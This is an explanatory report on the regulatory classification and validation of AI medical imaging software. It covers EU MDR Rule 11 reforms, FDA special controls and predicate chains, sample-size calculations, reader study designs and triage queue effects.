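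COCIR's argument is stronger as the text stands. Much software would fall into class I only if the phrase "in a non-serious situation" covered just software that treats or diagnoses, as the matching cell of the IMDRF grid suggests. Even then, only software that drives or informs the management of non-serious conditions would move down. Few diagnostic imaging tools fit that description, because people mostly have scans to check for serious or critical conditions.

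The literal wording could even move some imaging tools into a higher class. The first exception isn't limited to software that diagnoses, so the pneumothorax flag, which drives management in a critical situation with a risk of death, would meet the conditions for both IIb and III, and the higher class would apply. That would contradict the Commission's stated aim. RAPS reported that a speaker explaining the proposal said its objective was to align software classes better with clinical risk.

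For class IIa and IIb devices, the proposal would also have a notified body assess the technical documentation of one representative device, which could stand for a group, a category or the company's entire portfolio. A tool could therefore stay in class IIb and still get much less individual scrutiny, so this change may matter more for imaging companies than the new Rule 11.

COCIR wants to replace the distinction between driving and informing with the question of whether a health professional oversees the output. Software without oversight would be in class III for critical situations and IIb for serious ones, while software with oversight would be in IIa for both. Non-serious uses would be in class I either way. Automation would then be a factor in classification, at least in a simple yes-or-no form.

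The idea has considerable merit. COCIR argues that authorities can check whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it and can overrule it, whereas "drive" and "inform" overlap and companies can choose between them when they write the intended purpose. But a company could just as easily write "with professional oversight" into its intended purpose, and automation bias may make that oversight weaker than it sounds. COCIR says that oversight should be clinically meaningful and not merely formal, but that would be hard to establish from a document. COCIR's members would also benefit, since diagnostic tools for critical conditions would drop from class III to IIa whenever a clinician checks their output.

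The claim that IMDRF has moved on from "drive" and "inform" is overstated, because its 2025 document expressly keeps the 2014 framework. That document also recommends categorising software before counting any risk controls, so COCIR's scheme depends crucially on whether a radiologist's check is a risk control or part of the intended use. IMDRF lists autonomy as a feature of the software, which favours treating the check as part of the intended use.

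The proposal is not yet law. The Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, must also agree, and until then the existing Rule 11 applies.

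### The same two tools in other countries

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on the EU directives that came before the MDR. Under these regulations, software that provides a diagnosis directly is generally in class IIa, and software that only supports a diagnosis can be in class I. The MHRA has said it wants classification closer to IMDRF's approach. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, so many imaging tools on sale there have already been through the stricter European process.

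Canada has four classes, and Health Canada's guidance on software uses IMDRF's vocabulary. Diagnostic software is usually in class II, or class III if a wrong reading could put the patient in immediate danger.

China has three risk classes. Under its regulator's 2021 guidance, the class of AI software depends on what the software does and how well established its algorithm is. Software that assists clinical decisions with an algorithm not yet well established in medicine is in class III, the highest, while software that only processes images or takes measurements is in class II.

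Japan has four classes and generally places software that supports image diagnosis in class II or III. Its health ministry has stated that AI is a support tool and that a doctor remains responsible for the final diagnosis.

Applying these rules to the pneumothorax flag and to software that reports normal chest X-rays gives roughly the following results. A regulator might decide differently where the wording is open to interpretation.

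| System | Pneumothorax flag, with a radiologist reading every scan | Normal chest X-rays reported with no reader |
|---|---|---|
| IMDRF grid (I to IV) | III | IV |
| United States (I to III) | II, through 510(k) | II if the FDA accepts a De Novo request, otherwise III |
| EU, current rule and guidance (I to III) | IIb | III |
| EU, proposed rule (I to III) | IIb, or III if read literally | III |
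| Great Britain (I to III) | I or IIa | IIa |
| Canada (I to IV) | II or III | Probably III |
| China (I to III) | Probably III | Probably III |
| Japan (I to IV) | Probably II | Unclear, since a doctor must make the diagnosis |

The systems differ most in how they classify the triage flag. In Great Britain its manufacturer might be able to certify it without outside review, while in China it would probably be in the top class.

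They agree more about the autonomous tool, but mostly because it diagnoses serious disease, not because it works unchecked. Under the EU guidance, a tool that diagnosed the same conditions for a radiologist to confirm could also be in class III. In practice, classification can be more lenient than the guidance table. Oxipit's ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, received its CE mark in 2022 in class IIb, the same class the table lists for a tool that flags pneumothorax.

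## What does the FDA ask of each type of imaging software?

Almost all imaging AI sold in the United States is in class II, so what a manufacturer has to test depends on the type of device within that class. Most types of radiology software have their own section in the federal device regulations, available online in the eCFR, which defines the type and lists its special controls. New software that doesn't meet the controls for its type stays in class III.

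The FDA is still adding to the list. On 30 November 2026 it published section 892.2052, for software that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation (destroying diseased tissue, often with heat or cold), according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The classification dates from December 2023, almost three years before the text was added to the Code of Federal Regulations.

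| Section | Software | What the manufacturer must show | Reader study | Usual endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 892.2050 | Image processing and measurement | Use of standard image formats; the rest depends on the predicate | Not normally, except for some marking tools | Agreement with expert outlines or measurements |
| 892.2055 | Machine-learning measurement with a change control plan | Accurate output on independent test data | No | Measurement error, Dice coefficient |
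| 892.2060 | CADx for suspected cancer | Readers do better with the software | Yes | Change in readers' AUC |
| 892.2070 | CADe | Readers do better with the software | Usually | Change in readers' AUC or sensitivity |
| 892.2080 | CADt | Effective triage | No | Sensitivity, specificity and time to the alert |
| 892.2090 | CADe/x | Readers do better, and the software finds the right spot | Yes | Change in readers' AUC, plus accuracy of location |

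The FDA's requirements for the four computer-aided types share much of their wording. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm, fix the test protocol in advance, and include enough cases from "important cohorts" to calculate a confidence interval for each cohort's results. A cohort might be patients with a second disease that complicates the image, or scans from one make of machine. The labelling must summarise the tests and describe situations in which the software may fail.

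None of these sections sets a minimum accuracy or a number of cases or readers, and the triage section omits even the AUC of 0.95 expected of triage tools. FDA reviewers therefore decide a good deal case by case, and manufacturers often fall short at first. The agency gave some evidence of this on 1 April 2026, when it refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt experienced manufacturers from 510(k) review. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA had looked at all the devices it cleared over several years under one product code, which covers a narrower group of devices within a section. It had put every submission on hold, each time partly because of problems with the testing methods or results.

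### Image processing and measurement

Section 892.2050 covers software that enhances images, outlines organs, aligns scans from different machines or takes semi-automated measurements. Its special controls are three voluntary standards for storing, compressing and displaying images. These standards don't cover accuracy, so the evidence a manufacturer needs depends on what the predicate's manufacturer submitted and what the reviewer wants. Manufacturers of outlining tools usually compare the software's outlines with those drawn by experts.

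In June 2026 the FDA added section 892.2055, which covers machine-learning software that takes measurements and has a predetermined change control plan. The plan lets the manufacturer make agreed changes without a new submission. The section's controls require the manufacturer to assess accuracy with objective measures, such as the Dice coefficient or a Bland-Altman plot, which shows how far two measurement methods disagree. The manufacturer must also test on data independent of the training data and explain how people annotated the training images.

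Somewhat oddly, two programs that measure the same heart chamber can fall under different sections, and the one with a change control plan has far more detailed written requirements. Presumably the FDA wants a firmer baseline for software that will change without another review, but accurate measurements are just as necessary for software under the older section.

### Scores, marks and alerts

**CADx (892.2060).** This regulation covers software that characterises lesions suspicious for cancer. In refusing the petition, the FDA described the task as scoring a finding that the user has already identified. The manufacturer must show that the software "improves reader performance in the intended use population", which in practice means a reader study. A very accurate score could still fail if readers ignored it or were already as accurate without it.

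**Computer-aided detection, or CADe (892.2070).** The section names four uses: detecting breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, and lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays. The software may not triage patients or recommend a diagnosis. Testing must show that readers perform better with the software, though the section allows a mix of standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies "as applicable".

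Software that marks polyps on colon CT scans or nodules on lung CT scans is regulated under 892.2050, with the image-processing products, rather than with other marking tools. A tool that marks lung nodules on an X-ray must therefore by law improve readers' performance, but no such special control applies to one that marks them on a CT scan. The FDA covers the CT tools with non-binding guidance instead.

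**CADt (892.2080).** A triage tool may not mark any location on the original image or remove a scan from the queue, and every patient's scan is still read as usual. The FDA's product code description also rules out showing any image information beyond the alert, which would include a probability. The manufacturer has to show "effective triage" and provide standalone test results. Section 892.2080 mentions a shorter time to review as one possible measure of effective triage but does not require a particular measure.

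FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists five risks of these tools. The software can miss a positive scan, push other patients down the queue, run on the wrong patients or scanners, or fail altogether. Clinicians can also misuse the alert as a diagnosis. The order prescribes testing and labelling for all five risks. Testing the software by itself does little to prevent misuse, because no clinician takes part in the test, so prevention depends mainly on the label. The FDA's 2022 warning about stroke software suggests that labels had not been enough.

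**CADe/x software (892.2090)** has the most demanding requirements of the four. The manufacturer must show that the software improves readers' performance and must separately test the software's accuracy on its own, including whether it marks the right location. The readers in the study must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. The CADx section doesn't state this requirement, although the choice of readers can determine the result, since a general radiologist usually has more to gain from a cancer score than a breast specialist. The test cases must also represent the typical patient population, and the manufacturer may add extra cases only to include enough from important groups.

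Software that reports normal scans on its own fits none of these definitions, because a triage tool cannot take scans out of the queue and the other three types leave the reading or the decision to a clinician. It needs a new device type or premarket approval.

### What the difference looks like in a submission

Qure.ai's two chest X-ray products show how much the requirements differ in practice. The company tested the triage tool by itself, but in the reader study for the marking tool, qXR-Detect, 18 clinicians each read 301 cases twice, for about 10,800 readings in total.

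The marking tool's study took more effort than the triage study but covered fewer patients. Its 301 cases were spread over six categories of finding, which leaves few in each category and fewer still for a particular age group or make of scanner. The triage study estimates the software's accuracy more precisely but doesn't measure whether anyone reads better or worse with it. The two studies measured different things, so it is slightly misleading to say that the marking tool needed "more evidence".

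The FDA can also review triage software quickly. According to its records, the agency received the submission for Annalise Enterprise, a triage tool from Harrison.ai, on 28 November 2025 and cleared it on 3 March 2026. That took 95 days, less than half the time it took to clear qXR-Detect.

### How marking software left class III

Until 2020, a company that wanted to sell software for any of the four uses in the CADe section needed premarket approval. In June 2018 the FDA proposed moving these tools to class II, and it did so in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers*, an order published on 22 January 2020. For the two years before the order, mammography markers, which the FDA had regulated for nearly 20 years, were in class III while a new type of stroke-alert software was in class II, more because of their histories than their risks.

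The order replaced premarket approval with 510(k) clearance and the special controls described above. Manufacturers still had to run the central study showing that readers improved, but they no longer had to make the case for each product from scratch. The trade press described the change as a relaxation, as in Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*.

The FDA's main argument was that in the previous ten years it had received no reports of problems with these devices, and that the only recall concerned a product that a company had distributed without approval. One commenter wanted the special controls to include data collection after release, periodic retraining of clinicians and a quality assurance process. The FDA declined all three, arguing that its existing powers were sufficient and noting that it could still order surveillance of particular class II devices.

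The lack of reports is weak evidence that the tools worked well. When a radiologist misses a cancer that the software also failed to mark, the error looks like a missed cancer rather than a device fault, so nobody has an obvious reason to report it. The FDA made a similar point in 2026 when it responded to Harrison.ai's petition, which had claimed that radiologists would readily notice software changes that affected safety. The agency replied that the correct answer for a patient is often unknown when the software gives its output, and that a doctor may need a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram. If that is right, the lack of reports over ten years was less reassuring than the 2020 order implied.

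### When standalone testing is enough

Reader studies are expensive, so manufacturers have a strong interest in when they can skip one. The FDA's 2022 guidance on 510(k) submissions for marking software, written for the tools under 892.2050, gives the clearest answer. The manufacturer should always report standalone performance. It may not need a reader study if it runs its product and the predicate on the same cases, scores them in the same way, and meets two conditions:

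1. The new product is better on one measure and no worse on the other. It could find more lesions without adding false marks, for example, or make fewer false marks without losing sensitivity. A better free-response ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the average number of false marks per case, also counts.
2. Both its correct and its false marks are reasonably consistent with the predicate's in position and extent.

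The second condition matters because two tools can have the same sensitivity and find different lesions. An old and a new tool might each mark 80 of 100 cancers but have only 60 in common, so the new tool misses 20 that the old one found. If radiologists tend to overlook those 20, they will do worse with the new tool even though its sensitivity is the same.

A company updating its own product can usually meet these terms because it has the old version. A company whose predicate belongs to a competitor often can't run both products on the same cases, so it has to compare its results with published ones based on different cases and a different reference standard. The FDA thinks equivalence could be "extremely difficult" to show that way. It also recommends a reader study if the standalone results are worse than the predicate's, or if the marks differ substantially in a way that raises clinical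 concerns. A change of input, such as moving from film to digital X-rays, can lead it to recommend one too.

If a reader study is needed and the predicate's manufacturer ran a similar one, the new company can compare how much each product improved readers' performance. Having the same clinicians read the same cases with both products is a better comparison, but it requires access to the predicate.

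When a company compares an old and a new version of its software on the same cases, using cases it already has saves money. But if developers keep testing on those cases, they can end up adjusting the algorithm to suit them, so the FDA discourages reuse. A company that wants to reuse cases should limit how often each one appears, keep the developers away from them and log every access. It should also report results separately for the reused and new cases, because a much better score on the reused ones would suggest that the algorithm had been tuned to them.

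In comments on the petition, the American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, suggested relying on standalone tests more widely. It argued that if manufacturers could sell these tools only to sites where users can interpret images without them, studies of reader improvement might matter less, and the FDA could consider standalone criteria instead. The suggestion has some appeal because a large standalone test covers more patients for less money, but being able to read an image unaided doesn't make someone good at using the software's marks. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a companion guidance, notes that readers' performance can also depend on when the marks appear, what they look like and how many there are. Of these, a standalone test captures only the number of marks.

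### How a chain of predicates can drift

Once the FDA has cleared a device, another manufacturer can use it as a predicate for a new device, which can then become a predicate itself. The triage type began with Viz.ai's ContaCT, which sent alerts about suspected strokes. Its De Novo classification in February 2018 allowed it to serve as the first predicate. The resulting regulation covers any "time sensitive" radiological image, so the same route is now open to software for a collapsed lung, where the patients, images and consequences of delay are different.

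Performance can also decline along the chain. The 2022 guidance accepts non-inferiority studies in some situations. These aim to show that a new product is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. If the margin were three percentage points of sensitivity, and five products in a row were each worse than the one before by the full margin, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 75% without any of them failing its comparison. A real chain is unlikely to be that regular, and the route that avoids a reader study requires an improvement on at least one measure. Still, a series of acceptable comparisons doesn't show how the newest device compares with the first.

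Special controls are the main protection against drift, because they apply to every new product whatever its predicate. A CADx or CADe/x manufacturer has to show that readers perform better with the software, so the unaided reader remains the benchmark along the whole chain of predicates. However, an improvement can be statistically significant but too small to matter to patients. Triage software has a looser standard, "effective triage", and software under 892.2050 has almost none, so drift there depends mostly on how strict the reviewers are.

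The FDA's list of planned guidance for fiscal 2026 included a document on best practices for selecting a predicate, marked as under construction.

### The 2025 draft guidance

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of any AI-enabled device should include in a marketing submission. DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) describes the guidance as covering the whole life of the product, with main concerns that include data quality, bias, human factors and change management. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA releases draft guidance on AI enabled medical devices*, the FDA also wants a device description, evidence from performance validation, a risk management plan, and labelling that clearly explains what the AI does and its limits.

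For validation, this means testing the model on data that the developers did not use to build it, and reporting results for subgroups of patients as well as the average. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said developers must both train and validate their algorithms on data from the population they intend to serve, MedTech Dive reported.

Little of this is new for a company selling a cancer score or a triage tool, because the special controls already require results for important cohorts and a summary of the testing in the device's labelling. The draft would make the most difference to image-processing software under 892.2050, because the special controls there don't mention subgroups or independent test data. Even if finalised, the draft would be a recommendation, and a manufacturer could propose another way to meet the law.

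The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put it on the lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, to finish if resources allowed. It then moved the final version to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, alongside new draft guidance on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

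## How are the validation studies designed, and how many cases do they need?

The FDA's special controls do not specify how many cases or readers a study needs, so each manufacturer works out its own numbers, and much of that work is ordinary statistics. It is harder to decide which cases to include and how closely the readers' task should resemble their normal work.

### Testing the software alone

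A standalone test must use images from patients who are not in the training data, because a model trained on one slice of a patient's CT scan has an advantage on the other slices. Splitting one hospital's patients at random between training and test data has a similar weakness, because the model has already adapted to that hospital's scanners and practices. Patients from other hospitals, or at least from a later period, make a better test.

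The manufacturer also needs a rule for what counts as a correct answer, and the rule can change the result. Suppose a marking tool draws a 2 cm square box centred on a lesion that fills a 1 cm square. If a mark counts whenever its centre falls inside the lesion, the box is a hit. If the overlap must be at least half of the total area the two shapes cover, the box is a miss, because the overlap is only a quarter of that area. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) recommends fixing the rule before the test and reporting accuracy at several thresholds.

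Experts who supply the reference standard often disagree. One way to allow for this is to repeatedly redraw the panel from the available experts and recalculate the score, so that the confidence interval includes the uncertainty about the right answer. A missing reference standard is a worse problem. If a study counts only patients who had a biopsy, it leaves out the cancers that nobody suspected, and the measured sensitivity will probably be too high. Following up patients with negative results reduces this verification bias but takes time.

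Reusing a test set can inflate an algorithm's score even if the developers never look at the images. Suppose they try 20 versions of an algorithm on the same 139 cancers, and every version has a true sensitivity of 90%. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of them will score about 95% by luck. Real versions resemble one another, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still inflates the score of the version the company picks. Besides the limits on access described earlier, the FDA recommends drawing test cases at random from a larger pool that grows over time, and removing scans from outdated equipment.

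### How many positive cases

The usual formula for estimating a proportion, such as sensitivity, is

n = z²p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, a study needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 cases. Only patients who have the disease count towards this number. In a screening programme that finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, 139 cancers means about 23,000 consecutive examinations. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of three or four cancers per 1,000 for North America, which would raise the total to between 35,000 and 46,000.

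Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of cancers needed, to about 550. Margins are wider for subgroups. If the 139 cancers come equally from four makes of scanner, each make has about 35 and a margin of roughly ten points. An analysis of that size can reveal a serious failure on one scanner but not a drop from 90% to 85%. The FDA does not expect enough cases for statistical significance in each subgroup unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

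The formula also covers only estimating sensitivity, not proving that it exceeds a threshold. If the manufacturer has to prove that sensitivity is above 85%, and the true figure is 90%, a study with 139 cancers will fail about half the time, because the lower end of the confidence interval is above 85% only when the observed sensitivity is above 90%. For an 80% chance of success, the study needs roughly 300 to 360 cancers, depending on the statistical test.

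The formula fails when a study finds no errors, because p(1 − p) is then zero. The "rule of three" applies instead. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. A tool that misses none of 100 cancers could still have a true miss rate of 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases without an error.

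The rule is especially useful for claims about scans that software has cleared as normal. Suppose a tool clears 200 mammograms and none turns out to contain a cancer. The upper bound on the cancer rate among cleared scans is 1.5%, or 15 per 1,000, which is higher than the 6 per 1,000 in the whole screening population. A random selection of 200 mammograms would also contain no cancers about 30% of the time.

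### Enrichment and what it changes

Manufacturers usually enrich the test set with known cases to avoid collecting 23,000 examinations. The reader study in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* used 500 cases, half of them cancers. At 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, collecting those 250 cancers consecutively would have taken more than 40,000 examinations.

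Predictive values depend on prevalence, so those from an enriched set need correcting. For the example tool from earlier, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, 90% of positive calls are correct when half the cases in the set are cancers, but only about 5% are correct when 6 in 1,000 are. The arithmetic is simple, but it needs an estimate of prevalence from outside the study.

A manufacturer may also add unusually difficult cases, such as small polyps for a tool that marks polyps of all sizes. The FDA calls this "stress testing" and encourages it because it can show an effect with fewer cases. But it can exaggerate the average benefit if the software helps most with difficult cases. The agency advises against choosing cases according to how the software performed on them, since this could bias the results.

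Enrichment also affects the readers, and arithmetic can't correct for that. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports a test in which researchers added 100 mammograms to the normal screening work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases were cancers. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. The laboratory readers found cancers that radiologists had missed in routine work. Prevalence may not be the whole explanation, because the laboratory readers also knew that they were in a study.

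This could raise or lower the measured benefit of a tool. Alert readers leave fewer cancers for the software to catch, which would make it look less useful than it is. But a set where half the cases are cancers could also make the software look more useful, because readers can see that its marks are usually right and have good reason to follow them. In screening, about 19 of every 20 positive calls from the example tool would be false, and radiologists might get used to dismissing them.

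### The reader study step by step

Most reader studies follow a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) design, in which several clinicians read the same cases. The usual crossover version, as the FDA describes it, works like this:

1. The manufacturer fixes the endpoint, the analysis and the criteria for success in a written protocol.
2. It recruits readers who resemble the intended users and trains them on cases that are not in the test set. The experts who set the reference standard cannot take part.
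3. It divides the cases at random into groups A and B. In the first session, the readers read group A without the software and group B with it.
4. After a "washout" of at least four weeks, long enough for readers to forget the images, they read group A with the software and group B without it.
5. For each case, the reader first makes the decision they would make in the clinic, such as whether to recall the patient, and then rates their suspicion on a scale of, say, 1 to 100.
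6. Statisticians calculate each reader's AUC with and without the software and average the differences.

The swap cancels out differences between sessions, such as readers getting faster or more tired. This design suits software that shows its marks from the start. If the software is meant to act as a second reader, the study can use a sequential design, in which the clinician reads the image alone and then immediately rereads it with the marks. This needs no washout, but the extra time spent on the second look may itself improve the result. Readers may also put less effort into the first look because they know help is coming. To discourage this, the study can have some cases read only unaided and reveal which ones after the first reading.

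A study that measures AUC needs fewer cases than one that measures sensitivity and specificity, because the AUC uses every rating. However, the AUC can improve without changing any decisions. If a reader raises their suspicion of a cancer from 60 to 75 but would have recalled the patient anyway, the AUC may rise while the patient's care stays the same. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, readers' AUC rose modestly with AI, but their diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly. The FDA therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity, based on the readers' decisions, alongside the AUC.

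### Why readers matter as much as cases

The average difference in AUC would change if the manufacturer repeated the study with other cases or other readers. In the statistical model used by Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, the variance of that average difference works out as

(2/J) × [σ²(TR) + σ²(ε) − Cov₁ + (J − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

Here J is the number of readers. The term σ²(TR) reflects how much more the software helps some readers than others. The term σ²(ε) is the error variance of a single AUC, which comes mostly from the limited number of cases. The covariances arise because all readers read the same cases. Cov₁ links one reader's results with and without the software, Cov₂ links different readers under the same condition, and Cov₃ links different readers under different conditions. Differences in the readers' general skill cancel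 because the study compares each reader with themselves.

Adding cases shrinks every term except σ²(TR), which only more readers can reduce. Hillis and Schartz illustrate the effect with data from five radiologists who compared two kinds of MRI. The calculation for AI is the same, with "with software" and "without software" in place of the two scans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC difference of 0.05, a study would need:

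| Readers | Cases | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | More than 12,000 |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

The total reading work hardly changes between five and eight readers, but with three readers, even 2,000 cases are not enough. According to *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, once one radiologist has read 20 cases, having a second read the same 20 provides more information than having the first read another 20.

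A manufacturer could use fewer cases by treating the readers as fixed, ignoring the variation between them. With five readers, this cuts the requirement from 213 cases to 126, but the conclusion then applies only to those five readers and not to the others who would use the product.

According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 cases with the disease and 25 to 100 without it. If the MRI figures are a fair guide, studies at the lower end can reliably detect only large improvements. Qure.ai's study of its marking tool had 18 readers, more than is typical.

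A difference of 0.05 in AUC is large enough to matter. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a rise from 0.85 to 0.90 would lift sensitivity from about 57% to 70% at a specificity of 90%.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

A superiority study succeeds if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above zero. In a non-inferiority study, the interval can extend below zero as long as it stays within the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.03 and the AUC with the software is 0.01 higher, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.04. The software is non-inferior, but the study hasn't shown that it helps.

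A result of −0.01 with an interval from −0.028 to 0.008 would also pass the non-inferiority test, although the software probably makes readers slightly worse. A non-inferiority study therefore makes sense when the software offers another benefit, such as faster reading, and the margin is small enough that clinicians would accept the loss in accuracy. Using the same MRI data, Hillis and Schartz show that if the new method is truly better by 0.02, a non-inferiority study with a margin of 0.03 needs the same sample size as a superiority study designed to detect a difference of 0.05. If the two methods are equal, the non-inferiority study has to be much larger.

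Either kind of study can fail because it was too small, so Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting the confidence interval as well as the study's conclusion. The MRI comparison found a difference of 0.044, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.088, so the result was not statistically significant but didn't rule out an important difference.

### What a flag does to the queue

Patients benefit from a triage flag only if a radiologist opens the scan sooner, which depends on the queue. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) give formulas for the effect on wait times when a radiologist finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one.

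Suppose one radiologist is busy 80% of the time, scans arrive at random, and reading times follow an exponential distribution (many short reads and a few long ones) with a mean of 10 minutes. The software flags 10% of scans, close to the 10.8% that the example tool flagged earlier. A new scan first has to wait for any read in progress, which takes 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes on average. The rest follows from how much of the radiologist's time other scans take up:

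- **Without the software:** 8 / (1 − 0.8) = 40 minutes
- **Flagged scans:** 8 / (1 − 0.08) = 8.7 minutes, where 0.08 is the share of the radiologist's time spent on flagged scans
- **Unflagged scans:** 8 / [(1 − 0.08) × (1 − 0.8)] = 43.5 minutes

The average wait over all patients is still 40 minutes, because the software changes the order of the work but not the amount. A patient whose urgent condition the software misses waits 43.5 minutes, slightly longer than without the software. With 90% sensitivity, patients with the condition wait about 12 minutes on average, down from 40.

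The software saves more time when the radiologist is busier. If the radiologist is busy 10% of the time, flagged scans wait about 1.0 minute on average, compared with 1.1 minutes without the software. If the radiologist is busy 95% of the time, they wait about 10 minutes instead of 190. The time saving reported for Zebra Medical Vision's pneumothorax flag therefore depended on the workload in that test as well as on the software.

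These models also depend on assumptions about how people behave. In the earlier *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), Thompson, Levine and colleagues assumed that the radiologist drops the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. For a tool with 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity, with the radiologist again busy 80% of the time and each read taking 10 minutes, they estimated that it would save about 36 minutes per patient with the condition. They converted this into outcomes using a published estimate that 3.9% of stroke patients end up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment starts. That conversion is optimistic because it treats every minute saved in the reading queue as a minute saved before treatment, but the saving may be lost if the treatment team or the operating room isn't ready.

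The software can also delay care for patients with urgent conditions that it doesn't look for. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a queue of brain scans in which the software flagged only blocked arteries. Patients with a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull, had to wait longer. Their average delay was less than about 15 minutes at the setting that saved the most time for patients with blockages, but it grew to about 50 minutes as the software raised more false alarms. A standalone test can't detect this delay, which depends on the other patients in the queue.

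### Which design answers which question

| Design | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone test | How often the software is right | Whether clinicians do better with it |
| Queue model | How much sooner a radiologist would open flagged scans at a given workload | Whether treatment starts sooner |
| Retrospective reader study | Whether readers are more accurate with the software in controlled conditions | How much they gain at normal prevalence and speed, when their decisions affect patients |
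| Prospective study without randomisation | How the software performs on consecutive patients in routine use | Whether the software or some other change caused the result |
| Randomised trial | Whether using the software changes detection, delays or patients' health | Whether the result holds for other hospitals or later versions |

The case for a prospective study is strongest when the benefit depends on how clinicians behave in routine work, or when the software decides which patients a clinician sees. Randomisation becomes important when the claim is about patients' health, because changes in staffing and treatment over time can also affect it. The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. If a screening programme finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women and the software would raise that to 7, a randomised trial needs about 100,000 women in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting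 the difference. This is one reason large screening trials of AI are rare.

A paired study, in which radiologists read every woman's mammogram both with and without the software, needs far fewer women. If radiologists using the software found 1.5 extra cancers per 1,000 women but missed 0.5 that they would have found without it, about 16,000 women would be enough. But each woman receives care based on both readings, so the study can't compare the later health of women screened with and without the software.

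Triage tools need a different trial design. If a hospital randomised individual patients, flagged scans in one group would delay scans in the other, exaggerating the tool's benefit. Switching the alerts on and off for randomly chosen weeks avoids most of this, but the hospital must then account for the number of weeks as well as patients when it calculates how long the trial must run.

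## What clinical evidence does European law require?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the MDR, sets 23 general safety and performance requirements for every kind of medical device, from wound dressings to CT scanners. A device must perform as its manufacturer intends, its benefits must outweigh its risks, and any software in it must give reliable and repeatable results. European law has no list of requirements for imaging software comparable to the FDA's special controls, which a manufacturer can use to check a study design. Article 61, which the consultancy Oriel STAT quotes in its advice to software companies, leaves the manufacturer to "specify and justify the level of the clinical evidence" needed to show that a device meets the MDR's requirements. That level must suit the device's characteristics and intended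 purpose.

### Clinical evaluation

The MDR's name for gathering and judging this evidence is clinical evaluation. Every device needs one, whatever its class. The manufacturer has to:

1. write a plan that names the patients, the intended benefit and the outcomes that would show it
2. search for existing data
3. judge the quality and relevance of each source
4. run new studies where the existing data leave gaps
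5. write a report that weighs the benefits against the risks, given the current state of medical practice.

In the last step, a European manufacturer has to show that its product is acceptable compared with current alternatives, rather than with a predicate that may be years old. This should prevent the gradual decline that can occur when each device is compared only with an earlier one, although the MDR doesn't specify how to make the comparison.

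Software does not fit this scheme well. The MDR defines clinical data as information from the use of a device, drawn from sources such as clinical investigations, published studies and experience after sale. Most developers test imaging AI on stored scans, and an unpublished test of that kind is not clearly one of the listed sources. *Clinical evaluation of software*, by the consultancy Johner Institute, says the usual approach often makes little sense for software and points to an alternative in guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states' authorities.

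That guidance, MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020), uses the same three parts as IMDRF's framework. For the pneumothorax flag, published literature could show that a collapsed lung on an X-ray needs prompt attention, and a standalone test could show that the software processes images accurately. The third part requires the company to show a clinical benefit in the intended patients. The MDR's definition of benefit includes "a positive impact on patient management", so a shorter wait for a radiologist could qualify without proof that fewer patients die. The company can argue that it doesn't need to measure the wait because it can infer it from sensitivity and specificity, and the notified body decides whether to accept that argument.

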